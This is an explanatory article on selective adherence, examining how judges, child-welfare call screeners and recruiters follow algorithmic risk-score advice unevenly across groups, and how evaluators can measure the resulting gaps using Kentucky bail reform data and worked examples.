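# Selective adherence: evaluating decisions when people follow algorithmic advice unevenly across groups

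## How a score and a person make one decision

Selective adherence occurs when a person making decisions with an algorithm's help follows its advice more readily for some groups than for others. Courts, child welfare agencies and employers give a judge, call screener or recruiter a risk score but leave the final decision to them. The score is a number or label, produced by a statistical model, that estimates how likely an outcome is for one person. If the decision-maker follows the advice unevenly, a model that treats two groups alike can still lead to decisions that treat them differently. An evaluation therefore has to cover the algorithm, the decision-maker and the rules that link them, and judge this combined system by its final decisions and their results.

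### Three settings

Under Kentucky's bail procedure of 2011 to 2013, a pretrial services officer interviewed defendants after they were booked into jail and filled in a checklist of twelve yes-or-no questions for each. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, reproduces the points, which include 7 for a new charge while another case is pending, 2 for a prior misdemeanour conviction, 2 for a history of drug or alcohol abuse, and 2 for lacking a verified and settled local address. The maximum total is 24. A defendant with only these four risk factors has 13 points, the top of the "moderate" band. One more point, for having no verified means of support, makes the same defendant "high" risk.

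*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) reports that the officer telephoned a judge within 24 hours of booking and described the defendant and the alleged incident. The judge could hear the risk level, but not the points it was based on, and decided within a few minutes whether to require money for release. McKay describes a man arrested in the state in 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges who spent 83 days in jail before his trial because he could not pay the $7,500 bail a judge had set.

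Kentucky's courts, like many others in the United States, now use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The tool combines nine factors, including age, pending charges, past convictions and missed court dates. According to *How the PSA Works*, a guide from APPR, the organisation that supports courts in using the tool, the PSA rates the risk of a missed court date and of a new arrest, each from 1 to 6, and flags the risk of a new violent arrest. The judge usually has much more to go on, including the police report, the strength of the evidence and both sides' arguments. A judge can depart from a score because of information the model lacks, or because of what Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, call noise, such as a defendant's demeanour or the judge's own fatigue.

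In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a case begins with a call reporting suspected neglect. The call screener takes down the allegations, checks the names against county records, adds other members of the household and runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which the county has used since August 2016. The tool returns a score from 1 to 20, which estimates the probability that a judge will order a child's removal from the home within two years. The screener must then "screen in" the report for investigation or dismiss it.

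The screener's display depends on the score. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), if a household has a score of 18 or more and a child under 16, the screener sees the words "high-risk protocol" instead of a number, and the software preselects an investigation. If the score is 12 or less and every child is at least 7, the screener sees "low-risk protocol", and the software preselects dismissal. Intake supervisors can change either default, and regularly do. The investigator who visits the family never sees the score, so it can affect later steps only through the choice of which families to visit.

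Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, divide hiring into five stages: designing the job, finding candidates, screening them, interviewing and making an offer. An algorithm can be used at any stage. Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, uses one at the second, before any candidate has applied. A model compares the text of a vacancy with CVs from a database of more than 180,000, gives each pairing a match score and shows the recruiter a list of the highest-scoring CVs. The recruiter can view, click on and contact people from the list, or skip it and search by hand. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, report that recruiters view about 106 CVs per vacancy and contact about 23 people. The screen hides names, photographs and gender. Jobindex does not learn whom the employer hires.

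Candidates in a ranking compete for a recruiter's limited attention, and one who moves up the list pushes someone else down. Defendants with bail scores don't compete in this way, because a judge can release everyone who comes up on a given day.

### Score, recommendation and binding rule

A score is an estimate, and someone has to choose the policy rule that turns it into a recommendation, which is an action suggested to the decision-maker, such as "release". Kentucky's judges had scores without recommendations until June 2011, when a new law recommended release without money bail for every defendant at low or moderate risk. The scoring stayed the same. About 90 percent of cases fell into those two bands, but judges had granted such release in only 32 percent of cases before the law. The legislature's rule covered scores below 14, whereas Albright calculates that a rule matching existing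 practice would have covered only scores below 4. Both cut-offs are compatible with the same predictions, and the choice between them was political.

By design, the PSA produces scores but does not recommend release or detention, according to APPR's *About the Public Safety Assessment*. Each local court system writes a Release Conditions Matrix that matches scores to suggested conditions. APPR advises local teams to fit the matrix to their statutes, policies and resources, so two counties can attach different advice to the same scores.

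Albright places four possibilities on a spectrum from no algorithm to full automation. The examples below come from the settings already described, except for the spam filter, which *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives as a clear example of a fully automatic decision.

| Arrangement | What the person receives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | The case information alone | Allegheny County's hotline before August 2016 |
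| Score only | An estimate of risk | Kentucky bail decisions before June 2011 |
| Score and recommendation | An estimate and a suggested action | Kentucky bail decisions after June 2011 |
| Binding rule | Nothing to decide | An e-mail spam filter |

Real systems do not always fit neatly in one row, and a rule worded as binding may work as advice in practice. Allegheny's protocols are recommendations with a default, so doing nothing counts as agreeing. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services used stronger language in its older web text, where it wrote that allegations "must be investigated" when a score reached the "mandatory screen in" threshold. But staff followed the automatic screen-in for only 61 percent of the referrals it covered between December 2016 and November 2018, according to the department's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019).

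Conversely, a person with formal authority may lack the time, context or skill to use it and so "rubber stamp" the algorithm's output. In hiring, some systems eliminate candidates with no human involvement, according to SHRM, the American association for human resources staff, so recruiters may never see some rejections and have no chance to override them. In a survey that the trade outlet CPA Practice Advisor reported in *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*, 19 percent of hiring managers said that AI screens out some candidates under rules set by people, and 6 percent said that it can advance or reject candidates with limited human review. The managers were describing their own systems and may not know everything that happens earlier in the process. The 22 recruiters whom Surati and her colleagues interviewed believed that they kept final authority, though generative AI had often written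 the job criteria, the interview rubric or the summary they relied on.

### Adherence and override

Adherence means making the decision that the recommendation or score supports. An override is a decision against the advice, and it can be harsher or more lenient. A Kentucky judge who demanded money bail from a moderate-risk defendant after June 2011 made a harsher override. The judge needed to say only a few words to the officer on the telephone, such as "flight risk". An Allegheny supervisor who dismisses a high-risk call makes a more lenient override.

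Decision-makers have a reason to favour harsh decisions. McKay points out that a judge's mistake is visible only when a released defendant misses court or commits a crime, because nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have behaved well. Albright argues that a lenient recommendation offsets some of this pressure, because whoever wrote the recommendation then shares the blame for a bad outcome.

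Adherence means that a decision agrees with the advice, which does not show that the advice influenced it. A judge who would have released a defendant anyway still adheres to a recommendation to release, even though the advice did not change the decision. When there is only a score, adherence has no fixed meaning until someone specifies which decision each score recommends. Kentucky's law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, so a judge who released one had no recommendation to override.

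Selective adherence, in the broad sense, means following advice at different rates for different groups. In the original, narrower sense, which comes from Dutch experiments with simulated cases, it means following advice more when it matches a stereotype. For example, a supervisor might accept high-risk labels and doubt low-risk ones for minority families, and do the reverse for majority families. If the two kinds of label are equally common in each group, the supervisor's overall adherence rate could be the same for both groups. Detecting this pattern therefore requires comparing the groups separately on harsh and lenient advice.

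Selective adherence is easy to confuse with automation bias and algorithm aversion. Automation bias is deferring to an automated aid despite contrary evidence, whoever the case concerns. For example, a screener might leave a low-risk default in place while the caller describes an immediate danger. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, divide the errors of automation bias into omission, where a person fails to act because the system raised no alert, and commission, where a person acts on wrong guidance. Algorithm aversion is discounting advice because a machine gave it. The term goes back to 2015 work by Dietvorst and colleagues, which found, according to *Human aversion?* (2025), that people punish an algorithm for errors they forgive in a human. Its opposite is algorithm appreciation, which *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) defines as following identical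 advice more readily when it comes from an algorithm than from a person.

Each idea calls for a different comparison. To show automation bias, a researcher needs cases in which the aid was wrong and the person had evidence of it. To show aversion, the researcher needs the same advice from a human source. To show selective adherence, the researcher needs comparable advice about members of different groups. Selective adherence could appear even if all the advice came from a human colleague. A judge who defers to every score shows no selective adherence, but their decisions still carry over any differences between groups in the scores.

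### Why a fair model can produce unequal decisions

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) reported that a risk score used in Broward County, Florida, wrongly marked Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Northpointe, the company that made the score, disputed the analysis, and the debate focused attention on the model. Tests of a model's fairness compare its outputs or errors across groups. In effect, they evaluate the algorithm-only rule, which is the set of decisions that would result if people always followed the advice. *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019), a workshop report from the Computing Community Consortium (CCC), an American computer science body, pointed out that a fairness property of an algorithm's output need not hold for the actual decisions unless the decision-maker strictly follows the algorithm.

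Suppose a model recommends release for 60 of 100 defendants in each of two groups, and judges detain the other 40. If judges follow the release advice 90% of the time for one group and 70% for the other, they release 54 people from the first group and 42 from the second. The release rates differ by 12 percentage points even though the model recommended release equally often for both groups. Using an algorithm can also reduce unfairness. The CCC report cites a case in which algorithmic résumé screening reduced discrimination against non-traditional candidates, and an algorithm that fails a fairness test may still improve on what people did without it.

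Uneven overriding is one way a person changes the result. Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021), in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, show that the advice can also change what the person believes. Suppose a decision-maker wrongly expects one group to score ten points below another. In the paper's model, if the algorithm gives one pooled average for both groups, the decision-maker shifts both estimates by the same amount, and the ten-point gap remains. If it gives separate averages, the decision-maker moves each estimate towards that group's own record, and the false gap shrinks. Removing group membership from an algorithm, a common step towards making it fair, can therefore leave human decisions more unequal than keeping it.

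They then asked participants to judge how well test-takers had done in mathematics, giving them the average score of similar people as an aid. When that average ignored gender, participants rated women lower than men on average, although the women had done better. With separate averages for women and men, the difference became indistinguishable from zero. The authors call these results preliminary. They attribute the error mainly to participants misreading how education relates to performance among women, and found little sign that participants rated women lower than men with the same profile. The task was also very different from a court decision. The results still show that a decision may lack a property of the prediction it was based on.

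### When uneven adherence matters

An evaluator who finds selective adherence still has to assess its effect, because the same difference in adherence rates can be harmful, harmless or corrective. Some of the evidence from courts points to harm. Albright found that Kentucky judges departed from the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same algorithmic risk. In Virginia, where judges receive a risk assessment at sentencing, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that race predicted departures from the advice, with longer sentences for Black defendants. They read this as a possible sign of bias against an out-group. It is hard to be sure from the correlation alone, since judges also respond to facts missing from the data.

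Adherence can differ between groups without causing harm. Suppose supervisors dismiss more high-risk calls about one group because more of those calls repeat a report already under investigation. No child loses protection, and no family receives a needless second visit.

Departures from the algorithm's advice can also correct its errors. During the Allegheny tool's first year, a technical fault displayed incorrect scores for some referrals, and screeners' decisions tracked the correct scores, which they could not see, more closely than the incorrect ones they were shown. That case concerns error in general and does not compare groups. At Jobindex, the algorithm's lists were less balanced by gender than those recruiters put together by hand, and the most balanced lists came from recruiters who looked through the algorithm's list first and then searched for themselves. The recruiters chose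 which vacancies to consult the list for, so differences between vacancies may explain part of the result. But an auditor who counted every departure from the ranking as a fault would have penalized the recruiters who produced the most balanced lists.

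## Choosing the comparison and the measures

An evaluator has three sets of decisions to compare: those a person makes alone, those the algorithm would make alone, and those a person makes with the algorithm's advice. Decisions made with advice can look better than one of the other sets and worse than the other. A claim that a tool "made decisions fairer" therefore means little without a stated comparison.

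| Comparison | Question |
|---|---|
| Person with algorithm, against person alone | What did the advice change? |
| Person with algorithm, against algorithm-only rule | What did the overrides change? |
| Algorithm-only rule, against person alone | What would change if the advice replaced the person's judgement? |

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, work out how to make all three comparisons for bail decisions. A county deciding whether to adopt a tool needs to compare judges who have it with judges who do not. A court administrator who wants to restrict overrides needs to compare the judges' decisions with the advice. Comparing the advice with unaided judges' decisions is easy, because anyone with the case files can compute what the algorithm would have recommended, but the law often forbids letting the algorithm decide alone. If a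 tool gives only scores, each possible cut-off makes a different algorithm-only rule.

Once a tool is in use, decisions made by a person alone tend to disappear, so evaluators have to use older cases or arrange for some new cases to be decided without advice.

Kaya and Bogers compared all three regimes at Jobindex, using 58,765 vacancies from April 2023 to July 2025. Vacancies where the recruiter skipped the algorithm's list represent the person alone, and those where the recruiter looked through it represent the person with the algorithm. The lists themselves represent the algorithm-only rule, and Kaya and Bogers could include them for every vacancy because the system produces a list whether or not anyone uses it. The comparison between the two human regimes is the weakest of the three, because recruiters decided when to consult the list partly by how difficult a job looked and which industry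 it was in.

### Overrides and the group gap

The denominator of an override rate should be the number of cases with the same kind of advice. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a local formula turns the Public Safety Assessment's scores into a recommendation of either cash bail or a "signature bond", which is release without a deposit. Ben-Michael and colleagues give the counts for cases in which the judge saw the recommendation. The judge demanded cash in 70 of the 613 cases with signature-bond advice, or 11 percent, and granted a signature bond in 162 of the 335 cases with cash-bail advice, or 48 percent. Pooling the two groups gives an override rate of 24 percent, about twice the first rate and half the second.

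The same data show how far agreement can overstate influence. When the judge did not see the recommendation, the decision still matched it 70 percent of the time. Seeing it raised agreement to about 76 percent.

To study selective adherence, an evaluator needs four override rates, one for each direction in each group. They combine into the final release rate as follows. Let r_g be the share of group g that the algorithm recommends for release, h_g the share of that release advice that judges override, and l_g the share of detention advice that they override. Then:

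release rate of group g = r_g − r_g·h_g + (1 − r_g)·l_g

The first term is the release rate under the algorithm-only rule. The second takes away the people whom judges detain against the advice, and the third adds the people whom judges release against it. Subtracting group B's rate from group A's splits the group gap into a part from the advice, a part from harsher overrides and a part from more lenient ones:

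gap = (r_A − r_B) + (r_B·h_B − r_A·h_A) + [(1 − r_A)·l_A − (1 − r_B)·l_B]

In an invented example, an algorithm recommends release for 700 of 1,000 people in each group. Judges override release advice for 10% of group A and 25% of group B, and detention advice for 20% of group A and 10% of group B.

| | Group A | Group B | Contribution to gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release advice | 700 | 700 | 0 points |
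| Harsher overrides | −70 | −175 | 10.5 points |
| More lenient overrides | +60 | +30 | 3.0 points |
| Final releases | 690 | 555 | 13.5 points |

Judges release 69.0% of group A and 55.5% of group B. The advice recommends release at the same rate for both groups, so the 13.5-point gap comes entirely from overrides. More than three-quarters of it comes from judges detaining people the advice recommended releasing. Requiring judges to give reasons for releasing people against the advice would therefore address less than a quarter of the gap.

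Suppose that before the tool arrived, judges alone had released 60% of group A and 42% of group B, a gap of 18 points. The combined system has a smaller gap than that, but a larger one than the algorithm-only rule, which has none. A critic who blames the judges for the remaining gap and a county official who credits the tool with shrinking it can both be right. A tool can also widen the gap relative to past practice, as Albright found in Kentucky, where lenient recommendations had this effect for Black and white defendants with identical scores.

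Evaluators should report both groups' release rates alongside the gap. Here both rates rose, by 9 and 13.5 points, but a court could also have narrowed the gap by detaining more of group A.

The ratio between two groups' rates can change depending on which outcome the evaluator compares. Kaya and Bogers measure gender balance by dividing one group's selection rate by the other's, and illustrate their results with the "80% rule", an American rule of thumb for employment that treats a ratio below 80% as a warning sign. In the example, group B's release rate is 80.4% of group A's, which just passes. If the evaluator compares detention rates instead, 31.0% for group A and 44.5% for group B, the lower rate is only 70% of the higher. The difference is 13.5 percentage points in both cases.

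The three-part split needs care when the advice itself differs between groups. Suppose the algorithm recommends release for 70% of group A and 60% of group B, and judges override 10% of release advice and 20% of detention advice in both. They release 69% and 62%. The gap has fallen from 10 points to 7, and the split credits overrides with the 3-point improvement. That is correct as a comparison with the algorithm-only rule, but the judges did nothing different for the two groups. Group B simply had more detention advice for them to overturn. A second version of the split isolates uneven adherence:

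gap = (r_A − r_B)·(1 − h − l) − r·(h_A − h_B) + (1 − r)·(l_A − l_B)

Here r, h and l without a subscript are the averages of the two groups' rates. The last two terms are zero whenever judges override at equal rates, so this version assigns all 7 points to the advice. In the earlier example, where the advice was equal, the two versions give the same result.

Either way, this calculation only shows where the gap arises. The judges may have had good reasons for some of the overrides, and they might have behaved differently if the advice had been different.

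### Errors and unwarranted disparity

An evaluator needs outcomes to judge whether the decisions were right. Ben-Michael and colleagues define a correct bail decision by what the defendant would do if released without paying. The false positive rate is the share of defendants on whom the judge imposes bail, among those who would return to court and commit no crime. The false negative rate is the share whom the judge releases without bail, among those who would miss court or commit a crime. Computing both rates for each group shows how each kind of mistake is distributed across groups.

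Adding up the mistakes requires deciding how bad each kind is. Suppose one system wrongly detains 20% of all defendants and wrongly releases 5%, while another wrongly detains 10% and wrongly releases 10%. If the mistakes count equally, the second system is better, because 20% of its decisions are wrong instead of 25%. If a wrongful release counts four times as much as a wrongful detention, the first is better. Ben-Michael and colleagues leave this weight open and ask what range of weights makes one system better than another, so that readers can apply their own weight.

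*On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz, 2023) applies the usual fairness criteria to decisions instead of predictions and sorts them into three families. "Independence" requires equal decision rates across groups, "separation" requires equal error rates, and "sufficiency" requires that people who receive the same decision have the same chance of the outcome whatever their group. Many of these criteria are mathematically incompatible, so the evaluator has to choose among them based on how the decision affects people.

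Unwarranted disparity is a difference in how groups are treated among people who would have had the same outcome. It can be zero even when the groups' overall release rates differ. Suppose 80% of group A and 70% of group B would stay out of trouble if released, and in both groups judges release 80% of those people and 30% of everyone else. They then release 70% of group A and 65% of group B. The 5-point gap reflects a difference in risk, and two people who would behave alike have the same chance of release. If the judges closed the gap by releasing more people from group B alone, they would create an unwarranted disparity against group A.

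In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) estimate that two-thirds of the difference in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York City was unwarranted, meaning that it came from the release decisions themselves. *Measuring racial discrimination in bail decisions*, a question-and-answer summary of the study, attributes the other third to differences in the defendants' potential for misconduct. It also reports that 87 percent of judges released white defendants more often than equally risky Black defendants. Both results rest on estimates of what detained defendants would have done if released.

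The outcome measure may also be biased. The CCC report points out that future arrest is a poor measure of future crime. If police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, people with the same arrest outcome may have behaved differently, and an evaluator who treats them as equals will count some unfair treatment as warranted.

### Principal fairness

The measures so far sort defendants by what they would do if released. Imai and Jiang (2020), in *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making*, also ask what they would do if detained. The two answers together give four types of people:

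- "safe": no new crime under either decision
- "preventable": a new crime only if released
- "dangerous": a new crime under either decision
- "backlash": a new crime only if detained

A set of decisions meets principal fairness if, within each type, judges detain the same share of both groups. The idea is that people whom the decision would affect in the same way should receive the same decision.

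A "detention" decision is often a demand for cash bail, and some defendants pay it and go free, so a new crime can follow the decision. Imai and Jiang report that this happened in some cases in their court data.

They illustrate the idea with two groups of 500 people.

| Type | People in group A | People in group B | Share detained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 150 | 200 | 20% in both |
| Preventable | 140 | 160 | 50% in both |
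| Backlash | 60 | 40 | 50% in both |
| Dangerous | 150 | 100 | 80% in both |
| Everyone | 500 | 500 | 50% in A, 44% in B |

These decisions meet principal fairness even though the detention rates differ by 6 points. They fail a test based only on behaviour after release because, among people who would commit a crime if released, judges detain 66% in group A and 62% in group B. These rates differ because more of those people in group A are of the dangerous type. If nobody could commit a crime after a detention decision, nobody would be of the dangerous or backlash type, and the two tests would give the same result.

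*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) tests whether algorithmic advice makes decisions fairer. For each type of person, the evaluator measures the largest difference between groups in the rate of a decision, once for judges who see the algorithm's score and once for judges who do not. If the difference is smaller among judges who see the score, the score has made decisions fairer for that type.

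Nobody can observe a person's type, so the evaluator must estimate how common each type is. Imai and Jiang do this by assuming that detention never makes a crime more likely, which rules out the backlash type, and that the data contain everything the judge used to decide. The second assumption is hard to believe when the judge listens to both sides and sees the defendant at a hearing. The result also depends on the outcome chosen, since decisions can be fair with respect to new crimes but unfair with respect to missed court dates.

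### What override rates leave out

An auditor without good outcome data may instead check whether judges override the advice equally often for each group. Equal override rates show even adherence, but they don't guarantee fair decisions. In the earlier example with unequal advice, judges overrode at identical rates, and 7 points of the algorithm's 10-point gap remained in the decisions. If both groups were equally risky, those 7 points would be unwarranted.

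A single override rate per group can hide both selective adherence and a wide gap in decisions between groups. Suppose the algorithm recommends release for half of each group. Judges override 10% of release advice and 30% of detention advice for group A, but 30% of release advice and 10% of detention advice for group B. The overall override rate is 20% for both groups, yet judges release 60% of group A and 40% of group B.

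Even if override rates match across groups in each direction, judges may override the advice for the wrong people. For example, they could detain 10% of the defendants the algorithm advises releasing in each group, but act on real warnings in group A and on vague unease in group B. The overrides would then improve decisions for group A and worsen them for group B.

Equal override rates are not necessary for equal outcomes either. Suppose two groups carry the same risk, but the algorithm recommends release for 700 of 1,000 people in group A and only 600 of 1,000 in group B, because heavier policing has inflated group B's arrest records. If judges recognise the problem and reverse 100 of the mistaken detention recommendations for group B, while following all the advice for group A, they release 700 people from each group. They have then overridden 25% of detention advice for group B and none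 for group A. Overriding detention advice at the same rate in both groups could not have produced this result.

Some judges do correct errors in this way, though they seem to be a minority. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90 percent of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10 percent did better in both accuracy and fairness. An auditor could not tell the two kinds of judge apart from override rates alone.

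Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate how often people follow advice from how well they choose when to follow it. They define reliance as the probability that a person goes with the AI's recommendation when it differs from the person's own choice. This excludes cases where the two agree.

Suppose a judge and an algorithm disagree about 100 defendants. There are only two possible decisions, so either the judge or the algorithm is right each time. The algorithm is right in 60 cases and the judge in 40. Always following the algorithm would give 60 correct decisions. Guo and colleagues call this the baseline, meaning the score from always following the better of the two.

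In 50 of the cases, the judge has information that the algorithm lacks, and the judge is right in 35 of them. In the other 50, the algorithm is right 45 times. An ideal decision-maker would trust the judge in the first set and the algorithm in the second, and get 80 decisions right. This is the benchmark. Combining judge and algorithm can therefore add at most 20 correct decisions to the baseline.

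Suppose the real judge follows the algorithm 70 times, in 30 of the cases with new information and 40 of the cases without it. On average, the judge gets 60 decisions right, the same as by always following the algorithm. An ideal decision-maker who had to follow the algorithm 70 times would get 72 right. The judge could have gotten 20 more decisions right, but missed 8 of them by following the algorithm too often and 12 by following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues call the first part reliance loss and the second discrimination loss. "Discrimination" here means telling cases apart, not bias against a group.

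An evaluator can apply the same method to each group. Suppose the judge faces an identical set of 100 disagreements about a second group and again follows the algorithm 70 times, but now 40 of those 70 are cases with new information and only 30 are cases without it. The judge then gets 48 right. The judge follows the algorithm 70% of the time for both groups but makes 12 more wrong decisions about the second.

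The distinction also affects the choice of remedy. Guo and colleagues re-analysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law school admission test questions with AI help. The original researchers suspected that explaining the AI's answers had made people rely on it too much. People did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so telling people to trust it less would not have fixed the main problem. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained very little from also using their judgments.

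These measures require a record of what the person thought before seeing the advice. An experimenter can ask for this, but a court file usually holds only the final decision. Evaluators of a working system will therefore often have to settle for override rates and whatever they can learn about outcomes.

### When a fairer model leads to less fair decisions

Making a model satisfy a fairness test can make decisions more unequal if people follow its advice selectively. *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2023) models a decision-maker who, for each kind of case, either adopts the algorithm's recommendation or decides as before. The paper's main results concern people who deserve the favourable decision, but overall release rates can illustrate the problem. For example, the judges used to release 60% of group A and 42% of group B, and the algorithm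 recommends release for 70% of each. If the judges adopt its advice for group A and ignore it for group B, they release 70% and 42%, which widens the gap from 18 points to 28 even though the algorithm's own recommendations have no gap.

Ge and colleagues identify advice that cannot widen the gap between groups, however unevenly people follow it. The advice must not itself have a wider gap than the old decisions. For every kind of case, it must also be at least as favourable to the disadvantaged group as the old decisions were, and no more favourable to the advantaged group. In the example, recommending release for 55% of both groups would qualify. Group A's release rate would stay between 55% and 60% and group B's between 42% and 55%, so the gap could not exceed 18 points. The drawback is that group A's release rate could not rise, even if judges had been detaining too many people in both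 groups. Ge and colleagues also prove that in some settings no advice can do all three of the following: rule out a wider gap, be fair on its own terms and be at least as accurate as the unaided person.

In a simulation based on Virginia sentencing records, an algorithm built to pass an ordinary fairness test made decisions fairer on average, but less fair for 14 percent of the 170 judges. With the protected version, fairness fell for only two judges, and by a negligible amount. The simulation assumes that judges would follow a new algorithm in the same cases as the old one, which may not be true.

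The advice never changes the decision-maker's own beliefs in this model, but it does in the model by Gillis and colleagues, where the fairness constraint is to leave group membership out of the prediction. Suppose the decision-maker again expects a 10-point difference between two groups, but the true difference, among people alike in every other respect, is 2 points. If the prediction is the decision, the constraint works because a pooled average treats the two groups identically, while separate averages produce a difference of 2 points.

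With a person deciding, the order reverses. The pooled average leaves the 10 points in place, while separate averages move the believed difference towards the true one:

new difference = (1 − w)·10 + w·2

The weight w, which lies between 0 and 1, is larger when the averages rest on more past cases and smaller when individual results vary more at random. It also depends on how open the decision-maker is to changing their mind. If w is three-quarters, the difference falls to 4 points. The constrained model therefore produces the smaller disparity when it decides alone (0 against 2) but the larger one when it advises a person (10 against 4). Its advice is also less accurate in this case, so the constraint has no benefit to offset the extra disparity.

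The result depends on the decision-maker overestimating the difference. Someone who believed there was no difference would raise their estimate from 0 to 1.5 points after seeing separate averages, and the constraint would then reduce disparity as intended. The model also assumes that the decision-maker wants to be accurate and is simply mistaken. A person who dislikes one group may not respond to better information, and the law may forbid using group membership in any case.

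The choice of measure can change which decision aid appears fairer. In the mathematics experiment by Gillis and colleagues, which had 1,241 participants, those who saw gender-blind averages gave about equal ratings to women and men with the same mix of ages and education. Gender-specific averages raised these women's ratings relative to the men's, which brought the ratings closer to the true scores but widened the difference between the groups. The gender-blind aid was therefore fairer if judged by whether the ratings were equal, but less fair if judged by whether they were accurate for both groups.

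## Court decisions before and after advice is introduced

Courts record each bail decision, so when a legislature changes the advice that judges receive, an evaluator can compare decisions before and after the change. Kentucky's June 2011 reform, House Bill 463, suits this method unusually well because it added a recommendation for low- and moderate-risk defendants without changing how they were scored. The recommended decision was release without a money condition, which Albright calls "lenient bail".

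Albright studied about 131,000 initial bail decisions that district judges made between 18 March 2011 and 30 June 2013. The state revised the scoring formula on the first date and replaced the whole tool just after the second, so a given score means the same thing throughout.

### Difference-in-differences

The simplest calculation subtracts the rate of lenient bail before the reform from the rate afterwards. The result also includes the effects of anything else that changed in June 2011, such as pressure on judges to empty crowded jails. Difference-in-differences uses a second subtraction to remove these effects. High-risk defendants received no recommendation before or after the reform, so a change in their rate probably has some other cause. Albright subtracts that change from the change among low- and moderate-risk defendants and attributes the remainder to the reform.

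The remaining increase in lenient bail was about 15 percentage points, on a starting rate of 31 percent, so it became about 50 percent more common among the people the recommendation covered. Judges treated high-risk defendants much as before. The effect appeared at every score from 0 to 13. It was 14.8 points for defendants with a score of 0, who had received lenient bail 60 percent of the time before the reform, and 10.1 points for those with a score of 13, who had received it 18 percent of the time.

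The method assumes that the two groups' rates would have moved in parallel without the reform. Nobody can observe that, but an evaluator can check whether they moved in parallel before the reform. In Kentucky they did, though the formula changed in March, which left less than twelve weeks to check. The result also changes little when Albright adjusts for the charge, the judge, the county and the defendant's race and gender.

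### The 14-point cut-off

A second design compares defendants who scored 13, and so narrowly received a recommendation of lenient bail, with those who scored 14 and narrowly missed it. One point makes little difference to a defendant's predicted risk, so a sharp drop in lenient bail between 13 and 14 would suggest that the advice affected judges' decisions. The judges heard only the band, but Albright could work out each exact score from the checklist answers.

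After the reform, defendants just below the line were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail than those just above it, according to the April 2025 version of Albright's paper. But the officer also described defendants just below the line as "moderate" instead of "high" risk, and about 40 percent of them had a prior felony conviction, compared with about 60 percent just above it. Both differences already existed before recommendations began in June 2011, and the gap in lenient bail in that earlier period was 6.5 points. Subtracting the earlier gap from the later one, which economists call a difference-in-discontinuities design, leaves 6.2 points for the recommendation.

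One complication remains. The law also made it compulsory to consider the risk level, which had been optional. If some judges started hearing risk levels only in June 2011, part of the 6.2 points comes from the label and not from the recommendation. To find out how large that part could be, Albright looks at the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The jump there was 7.9 points before the reform and 9.9 points after it. If the judges who were new to the labels reacted to them as the others did, judges had already been using the labels in 7.9/9.9, or about 80 percent, of cases. The effect of the recommendation is then:

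R = 6.2 − 0.20·L

Here L is the effect, in points, of hearing "moderate" instead of "high". Its exact size is unknown, but the old jump of 6.5 points was 0.80·L plus the effect of the felony records. Assuming that a felony record never makes a judge more lenient, L is at most 6.5/0.80, or 8.1 points, and R is between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Only 16 percent of defendants with a score of 14 received lenient bail, so the recommendation raised the rate near the line by 30 to 40 percent. The March 2024 version of the paper gave this effect as almost 50 percent, and McKay repeats that figure.

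Difference-in-differences covers all defendants at low or moderate risk, but it measures the effect of the whole reform, including the compulsory use of risk levels. The cut-off design isolates the effect of the recommendation, though only for defendants close to the cut-off.

### A third subtraction, by race

An evaluator can learn whether the reform helped one group more than another by calculating the difference-in-differences for each group and subtracting one from the other. The rates of lenient bail in this table are invented but close to Kentucky's.

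| Defendants | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, low or moderate risk | 31% | 49% | +18 points |
| White, high risk | 16% | 17% | +1 point |
| Black, low or moderate risk | 30% | 40% | +10 points |
| Black, high risk | 16% | 17% | +1 point |

The reform's effect is 17 points for white defendants and 9 points for Black defendants. The triple difference is the 8 points between them. A regression makes all the subtractions at once and can adjust for other facts about the case:

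lenient bail = β₁·(covered × after) + β₂·(covered × Black) + β₃·(after × Black) + β₄·(covered × after × Black) + controls

"Covered" is 1 for a low- or moderate-risk case and 0 for a high-risk one, "after" is 1 from June 2011 onwards, and "Black" is 1 for a Black defendant. The coefficient β₄ is the triple difference, which is −8 points in the example. Differences that stay constant over time do not affect β₄. For example, if Black defendants with a given score always faced somewhat more serious allegations than white defendants with the same score, this would lower their rate both before and after the reform.

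In the March 2024 version of the paper, Albright estimates that the reform raised the rate of lenient bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. The triple difference of 8.0 points is statistically significant but imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1 to 15 points. Before the reform, judges granted lenient bail at similar rates to Black and white defendants at low or moderate risk. Afterwards, white defendants at those risk levels were about 10 points more likely than Black defendants to receive it. Among high-risk defendants, there was no consistent racial gap in either period.

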